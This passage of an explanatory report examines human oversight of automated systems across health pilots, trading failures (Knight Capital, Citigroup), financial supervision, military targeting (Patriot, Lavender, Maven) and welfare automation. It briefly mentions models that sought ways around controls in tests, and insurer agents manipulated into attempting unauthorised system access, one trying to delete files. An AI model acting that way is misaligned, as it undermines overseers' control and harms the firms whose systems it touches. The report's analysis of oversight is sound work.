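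The state nevertheless widened the programme in October, approving three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne service is the first in the programme to issue initial prescriptions, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

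A first prescription demands more of the system than a renewal, because no earlier doctor has made the diagnosis. The state has therefore limited Nolla's AI, which writes first prescriptions, to treating mild acne with approved medicines that patients apply to the skin. Legion Health, which like Doctronic handles renewals, must pass a patient to a clinician if its system detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

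Outside scrutiny has also grown. Critics complained in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation, and the state has since begun one. Reviewers from outside the office must now clear new proposals, and a working group of the medical board sees them before approval. The number of proposals could strain this system. Officials have asked the board to help assess about 40 of them, and the check on Doctronic's existing results depends on ten volunteers.

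Moving between phases also still depends partly on judgement. According to the office's guidance, a typical pilot must reach a numerical rate of agreement with clinicians before review becomes lighter. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement, escalation and completion rates as measures, but its description of the three phases sets no pass marks. Its twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

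## Finance: incident investigations and supervisors' surveys

Utah's pilot received about 260 requests a month, few enough for a doctor to review each one, whereas trading software can complete more than a thousand trades in a second. Long before AI agents existed, financial firms therefore had to find ways to control software whose trades nobody could approve one by one. When those controls fail badly, regulators can obtain the firm's records and publish a detailed account of the failure.

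### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned and cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a routine called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

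Power Peg sent out small orders until they added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the order was filled, and nobody retested it. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

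At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

When trading began, the eighth server processed 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders for each of them. Over 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

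Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the positions were in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block an order. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

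Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the problem while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is a natural response to a fault.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed only that system and did not review its controls more broadly. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on access to markets.

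### Citigroup, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

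A failed data feed then hid the mistake. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without the feed, the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for the sale. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. At two seconds each, reading them all would have taken nearly 24 minutes. Some reported *hard blocks*, which cancelled an order and could not be overridden by any trader. Most reported *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss all at once. One soft warning should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the value could not be found. The trader dismissed the soft warnings without scrolling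 down. A final box displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders after sales had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
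| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Software stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value. The trader had to confirm the basket at two points, and neither step stopped any of it. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

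The staff responsible for monitoring did not catch the error. The usual desk had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds and did not escalate them. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of those alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

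At 09:07, the trader noticed that a risk screen showed a growing $800 million bet on falling prices instead of the expected bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Checking one number against a clear expectation worked better than hundreds of alerts, much as plotting a fly's front legs did in the laboratory.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

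### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's router followed fixed rules, and Citigroup's software carried out an order that a person had mistyped. Neither system was an AI agent, and neither could look for a way around a control, which some of Anthropic's models did during tests. An agent can also make mistakes that are harder to express in numbers, such as misreading an insurance policy.

The problems with speed do apply to AI agents. Knight's staff noticed the trouble almost immediately but needed 45 minutes to stop it, because they first tried to understand it. An institution that runs agents could face the same choice between diagnosing a fault and shutting everything down. Staff can act faster if someone has decided beforehand when to stop the system without waiting for an explanation.

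The cases also show that sending a warning to a person does not amount to oversight. Knight's emails went to people who had no instructions to act on them. Citigroup's pop-up listed hundreds of warnings together, and the trader could dismiss the list with one click. The trader was also the only person confirming the order, and was looking for 58 million. A second person who was not expecting that figure might have questioned the final total, though a hurried colleague could have clicked "OK" too.

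### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

Financial firms rely on automated controls as well as people to stop a runaway system. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, look wrong in price or size, or seem to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. In the UK, Citigroup breached both the FCA's Rule 7A.3.2 on market conduct, which requires systems that prevent erroneous orders, and the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading.

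A limit on total exposure reduces the damage from slow human reactions. If positions build up at a steady rate *r*, the most a fault can accumulate is roughly

min[*L*, *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)],

where *L* is the limit, *t*₁ is the time people take to notice the fault and *t*₂ is the time they then take to stop it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. A firm-wide limit of $1 billion would have stopped the router in about seven minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $70 million instead of $460 million. Such a limit also has to count orders that the firm has sent but not yet completed, which Knight's existing limits did not.

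People still have to choose a limit *L* that is high enough to let through the largest legitimate trade and low enough that the firm can survive a mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA considers such a block the main control that would have prevented the incident, but the London desk had none until eleven days afterwards, when Citigroup added one at $4 billion. That would stop a repeat of the $444 billion error but still allow a basket almost 70 times as large as the trader intended.

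London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, but 349 orders just under that limit could in principle total almost $700 billion. The invented insurer made the same mistake when it capped each payment at €5,000 but not the night's total. Citigroup has since cut its limit per order to $250 million.

Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

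A kill switch stops a system that is already running. Rules under MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Someone usually has to decide to use the switch, but a firm can also make the shutdown automatic. Knight had set some of one trading group's strategies to stop automatically if they lost more than a set amount, but it had not done this for the router. A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, and Knight still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions when its router stopped.

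Exchanges can halt trading for everyone when prices move sharply, and MiFID II requires trading venues to be able to do so. US exchanges have market-wide halts that apply after large falls in a leading share index. A halt loosens the tight coupling that Perrow considered dangerous, because it gives people time to find out what is happening. But it also stops firms that have done nothing wrong, and a fault spread over many stocks may not trigger one. Knight was trading 154 stocks, and the SEC reports that prices moved more than 10 percent in 37 of them.

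These controls work well for faults that are large or fast. They would not have helped with the insurer's misread invoices, because each inflated payment could be below the cap and the night's total could look normal.

### What investigations leave out

Regulators investigate the days when controls fail badly enough to attract attention. Their findings don't include how often the same controls worked, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also can't show whether the staff involved were unusually careless. The SEC does not report how many similar emails Knight's staff received on other mornings. If they received hundreds in a normal week and none ever mattered, ignoring them was a predictable response to false alarms, but the failure looks worse if such emails were rare.

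The Citigroup case has the same gap. Judging the pop-up would require knowing how often traders dismissed its warnings, how many of the orders they then placed were wrong, and how often a warning led someone to correct a mistake. The regulator's description of 2 May fits both a flawed but useful control that had prevented a hundred smaller errors and a useless one that traders always dismissed.

Hindsight also makes causes look more obvious than they were. Once investigators know that a server lacked the new code, the 97 emails stand out from everything else staff received that morning. A firm could learn more about ordinary days by recording near misses and dismissed warnings, and by placing false orders in a test copy of the system to see who notices.

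### Automation and agents in finance

Surveys of firms cover ordinary use, although in less detail. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report draws on meetings with industry and on surveys, including the Bank of England's 2024 survey of AI in UK finance. It describes the most advanced use at international banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment companies.

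Banks commonly use AI to detect fraud, process documents and assess credit risk, but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the parts of the business that deal with customers and markets. Insurers increasingly use it in claims handling and underwriting, and trading firms use it to choose investments and forecast price swings.

This shows where firms use AI, but not how many decisions are made without a person involved. Counting AI tools would not show that either. A bank might have 50 tools that draft documents for staff and one that blocks payments on its own, and that one tool could make more decisions in a day than the staff who use the other 50.

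The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks increasingly use AI agents in fraud detection and payments. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the financial software supplier Taktile, gave a more specific account of who approves what, describing to Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, how an insurer can divide up a claim.

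| Task | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|
| Read the documents and compare them with the customer's cover | Agent |
| Apply rules that must always give the same answer | Ordinary software |
| Routine claims | Go ahead automatically |
| Unusual claims | Person |
| Changes that an agent proposes to the decision process | Person approves after a test on past cases |

Wehmeyer says that banks and insurers often begin with a narrow group of simple cases and automate more as the agent proves accurate. This is a staged release like Utah's pilot, except that the firm decides when to automate more cases. Wehmeyer sells this kind of system, so the account is better evidence that the design is common than that it works well.

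Wehmeyer also warns managers against judging an agent by the share of cases it handles alone, because that share can rise while the agent approves bad loans. Wehmeyer worries most about an error that "looks right". An insurer could look for such errors by having people review a random sample of routine claims as well as the unusual ones.

### Supervisors' positions in 2026

Financial supervisors have long expected banks to validate their models by testing them before use and checking their results afterwards. This is easier for a model that calculates a credit score than for an agent that can choose its own steps. In February 2026 the Bank of England discussed the problem with regulated firms. According to the Bank's summary of the meetings, quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*, traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, and agentic AI "challenged"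 the idea of a human in the loop. Firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

The remarks came from discussions with firms, which have an interest in lighter approval requirements, so Shaping Tomorrow goes too far in treating them as an admission by regulators that oversight cannot keep up. The firms may still be right, since Citigroup's pop-up shows that an approval can add little oversight.

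In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators changed their guidance on model risk to clarify that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI". The change removes only one set of guidance, and banks remain responsible for their decisions, though it could be read as letting them deploy agents without the checks that a simple credit model must pass. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, still called for "human oversight embedded in workflows" in its spring report, and the three were preparing to ask for views on how to manage the risks of AI models. For now, banks have less guidance on how to validate agents just as they are starting to use them.

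The FSB's June report contains 12 recommended practices, one of them on human oversight. The FSB suggests that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as whether to pay a health insurance claim. To follow this advice, the hypothetical insurer would need many more reviewers or would have to settle claims more slowly.

For agents that handle money, the FSB's suggestions include:

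- approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- a list of actions that the agent may never take, or may take only with approval;
- a record of each transaction and of the main steps that led to it.

The FSB report also recommends that when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, the firm should investigate whether they are rubber-stamping them. It recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and assigning monitoring to people who did not build the system.

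The FSB accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring as the number of systems grows, while people respond to its alerts and remain accountable. Citigroup's covering desk was also supposed to respond to alerts in 2022, but the alerts did not help because nobody escalated them. AI monitors could send fewer and better alerts, but firms would still need to test whether staff act on them.

The consultation closed in July. The GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, asked the FSB to keep to broad principles and not to turn its case studies into detailed rules. The FSB published the final report on 15 October, and its 12 practices remain voluntary. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people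 could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB (2026) had already said in June that it did not intend to set an international standard, so the practices' voluntary status was not a concession to the industry. The law firm Skadden nonetheless expects the practices to influence how national supervisors examine banks, and advises firms to compare their own controls with the list (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

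## Defence: accident inquiries and reporting from wars

A military strike cannot be undone, whereas Knight Capital could sell the shares that its router had bought by mistake. Armed forces have used highly automated weapons for decades, and official inquiries into accidents describe in detail what the people in charge could see and do. The evidence on newer AI tools that help choose targets is much weaker. Most of it comes from anonymous soldiers, the armed forces themselves and people who helped build the tools.

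### Two aircraft in eleven days

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and friendly aircraft are easier to mistake for enemies.

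In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's radar had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

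The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

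As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

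US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain the mistake. The two accounts disagree on whether anyone intended to fire. Central Command's is the official finding, but Hawley's is an expert's reconstruction that explains where the false track came from.

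In both accounts, the extra check failed. Central Command found that matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But units with similar equipment can make the same mistake, as AI models can, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Why the power to refuse gave little control

Formally, people could have prevented both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, and operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the second shot, a recommendation Hawley considered hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command also found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had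 followed the rules of engagement.

The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had little basis for refusing to fire, because most of their evidence came from the system they were supposed to check. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that this crew had practised more on generic threats than on false alarms. They also had reason to believe that waiting could kill them, and a reviewer who expects a missed threat to be that serious will act on fairly weak evidence.

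Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. But by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, although this was only about one in 20,500 flights. For friendly aircraft to make up just 1 percent of its engagements, Patriot would have had to hit no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000.

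The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and called for more control by operators. Hawley doubts this is easy to achieve. US policy already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. Hawley argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The general in charge of Army air defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge expected out-of-practice operators to fail in these conditions. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software also contribute to accidents.

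After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, but Hawley points out that there were also no more ballistic missiles to stop, and that crews often have too little time to ask permission when one is coming. The Army later added checks and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley nonetheless supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm anyone approving shots one by one.

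People can also be slow to stop a mistake that has already begun. In December 2024 the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that almost five minutes passed without an order to stop, although a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us."

### Twenty seconds per target

Some military software helps analysts choose whom or what to attack, whereas air-defence crews react to objects that appear on a screen. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their sources were anonymous intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims.

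One source quoted in Longreads' extract *Lavender* (2024) recalled normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to the report, officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Ynetnews cites the sources as saying that the military approved extensive use of the system after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and put Lavender's accuracy at 90 percent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, discusses the implication that the military considered an error rate of about 10 percent tolerable.

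If these figures are right, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 mistakes, and one officer could approve it in about five and a half hours. Checking the target's sex would remove any women from the list but none of the wrongly identified men. Even a fully attentive officer would therefore catch few of the mistakes, and extra time would help only if the officer used it to examine the intelligence.

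The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot by itself justify an attack. Its procedure has several steps:

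1. A trained analyst examines the intelligence and identifies the target.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after advice from other specialists.
4. Before each attack, staff weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes its rules while the sources describe what they did, and a 20-second glance is still a human decision. But they conflict on whether officers had to look at the intelligence behind a name. The military's statement includes no figures for time per target, rejections or errors, which would best answer the allegation.

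Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But in *Gaza*, the organisation acknowledges that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how much other intelligence it used alongside them. The 20 seconds remains one person's estimate of their own practice and may not be typical of the military as a whole.

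### The Maven Smart System in exercises and war

The US military's main AI platform for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built around software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures, and analysts check the labels. The system then uses factors such as distance and time to strike to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could attack a target. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same platform.

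The best published staffing figures come from exercises. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed military staff and contractors and observed one development exercise of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped units would eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

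Maven has since been used on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes a similar figure to The Washington Post. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000. Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

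None of these accounts gives the number of people who reviewed the targets, so any figure for human attention depends on an assumption about staffing. The average is

minutes per target = (people on duty × minutes worked) / number of targets.

The table applies this to a cell of 20, the size in the exercises, and for comparison to a staff of 200.

| Case | Decisions or targets | People on duty throughout | Human time for each |
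|---|---|---|---|
| Army's goal | 1,000 in an hour | 20 | 1.2 minutes |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 in 24 hours | 20 | 29 minutes |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 in 24 hours | 200 | 4.8 hours |
| First month in Iran | 13,000 in 30 days | 20 | 66 minutes |

The calculation assumes that everyone on duty only examines targets. This makes the times too long, since staff also choose weapons, assess damage and consider targets they then reject. It also assumes that all the examination takes place during the period shown, which probably makes the times too short for the first day, because planners may have prepared many of those targets before the war. The real staff could also be much larger than 20. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim about how fast the number is growing.

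An average across the staff is also a poor guide to how much time the person giving final approval had for each target. If one commander had approved all 1,000 targets on the first day without a break, that commander would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten commanders sharing the work equally would each have had over 14 minutes per target. To judge how closely people controlled these strikes, outsiders would need to know how many people had authority to approve them and how often they refused.

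### More time for judgement, or more strikes

Supporters of these tools argue that the old methods wasted most of an analyst's time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme that produced Maven, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. A system that gathers the data could let people spend far longer on each decision.

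Judging by the exercise figures, much of the saving seems to have gone into using fewer people. If Cukor's estimate applied to the Iraq-era cell, its 2,000 staff did the work of about 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 that spent all its time on analysis would have only a third as much analysis time for the same output. The comparison is rough because Cukor was speaking generally and Maven may also make the analysis itself faster. Still, automating data gathering does not guarantee more human thought per target, because an army can cut staff or strike more targets instead.

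CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or quality of judgement, but gives no error rates. The Israeli military told The Washington Post, whose report appears in the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Better information could do this, for instance by revealing that civilians have entered a building. But both claims come from people with an interest in the systems or from accounts that rely partly on such people, and neither comes with data that outsiders could check.

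Critics reply that armed forces mainly use the speed to hit more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders were using the systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that operators had very little time to review them. By July, according to Axios's sources, the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet the war continued. A critic quoted in the NZ Herald argued that in Gaza the added speed and a greater tolerance for civilian casualties had together led to more deaths.

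More detections can also create decisions that nobody would otherwise have faced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Shabibi also found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased. But the military keeps secret which strikes the software supported, so this does not show that the AI caused the increase.

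The deadliest known case in the Iran war shows why the time available for approval is only part of the problem. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, which attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its own investigation, so AI's role remains unproven. If an old record was at fault, a reviewer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. The mistake would have been discovered only if the reviewer had a recent picture of the building or someone had acted on the warnings.

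Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Militaries that do not assess their AI-supported strikes cannot tell whether the tools are helping. Hudson goes further, calling for a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The pause would be similar to a trading halt in finance. An automatic pause could give an enemy an advantage, and even a reason to stage or exaggerate civilian deaths, so the rule would need a quick way to establish the facts.

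At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question the AI. In the nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft, people with the most background in AI deferred to it least, but nobody has published a comparable test of Maven's users.

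### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

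The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. US officials have argued in international talks that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a rule suited to a mass missile attack would be far too loose for an attack on a house. But that standard is hard to enforce without figures for time, training or detection. The 2023 text also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, a role much like Patriot's.

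Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person orders each strike, whether that person takes an hour or 20 seconds. Probasco lists the directive first among US policies on the responsible use of military AI, but the directive's central definition concerns what a weapon can do alone, and the main worry about Maven is how well people examine its suggestions.

Governments have discussed similar questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many want a binding agreement that bans some autonomous weapons and requires human control over the rest, and the UN Secretary-General called for one by 2026. Others, including the United States and Russia, have preferred to rely on existing law. The talks require consensus, so a few states can block a result that most support. Negotiators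 have worked on draft language about "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as the American phrase. No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons is in force.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

A supplier can try to set its own limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it has powered Maven's language functions, which summarise documents, answer questions and suggest courses of action. According to CSIS, Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

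The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in their Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. A private supplier answers to its owners and customers, and could fail the military during a war by changing its model or objecting to an operation. The Pentagon had also made itself dependent on one company. Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research, said that replacing Claude on classified systems was difficult and that the department would never again rely on a single model.

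Anthropic holds that some uses should stay off limits even where the law allows them. A supplier also knows where its product is unreliable, and companies in other industries routinely refuse to sell for purposes they consider unsafe. Where the law is as flexible as Directive 3000.09, "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the customer. However, contract terms give the supplier little control if it cannot see how the military uses the model on a classified network.

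The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

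The appeals court sided with the government on whether it may exclude a supplier, but did not address how much human judgement a strike requires. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have meanwhile agreed to provide their models on classified networks. Even if Anthropic had kept its terms, which restricted weapons that act without a person, they would not have set a minimum standard for the people who approve Maven's targets.

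## Government: commissions, audits and court rulings

Welfare agencies make far more decisions than armies do, and their mistakes can be just as hard for the people affected to contest. But when an automated welfare system fails, inquiries, auditors and courts can force officials to hand over documents. These provide especially detailed evidence about two systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, from which agencies removed human checks. Both systems relied on automated rules and predate AI agents.

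### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. It had made such comparisons for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only led a compliance officer to open the file. The officer looked for an explanation, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact payment details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

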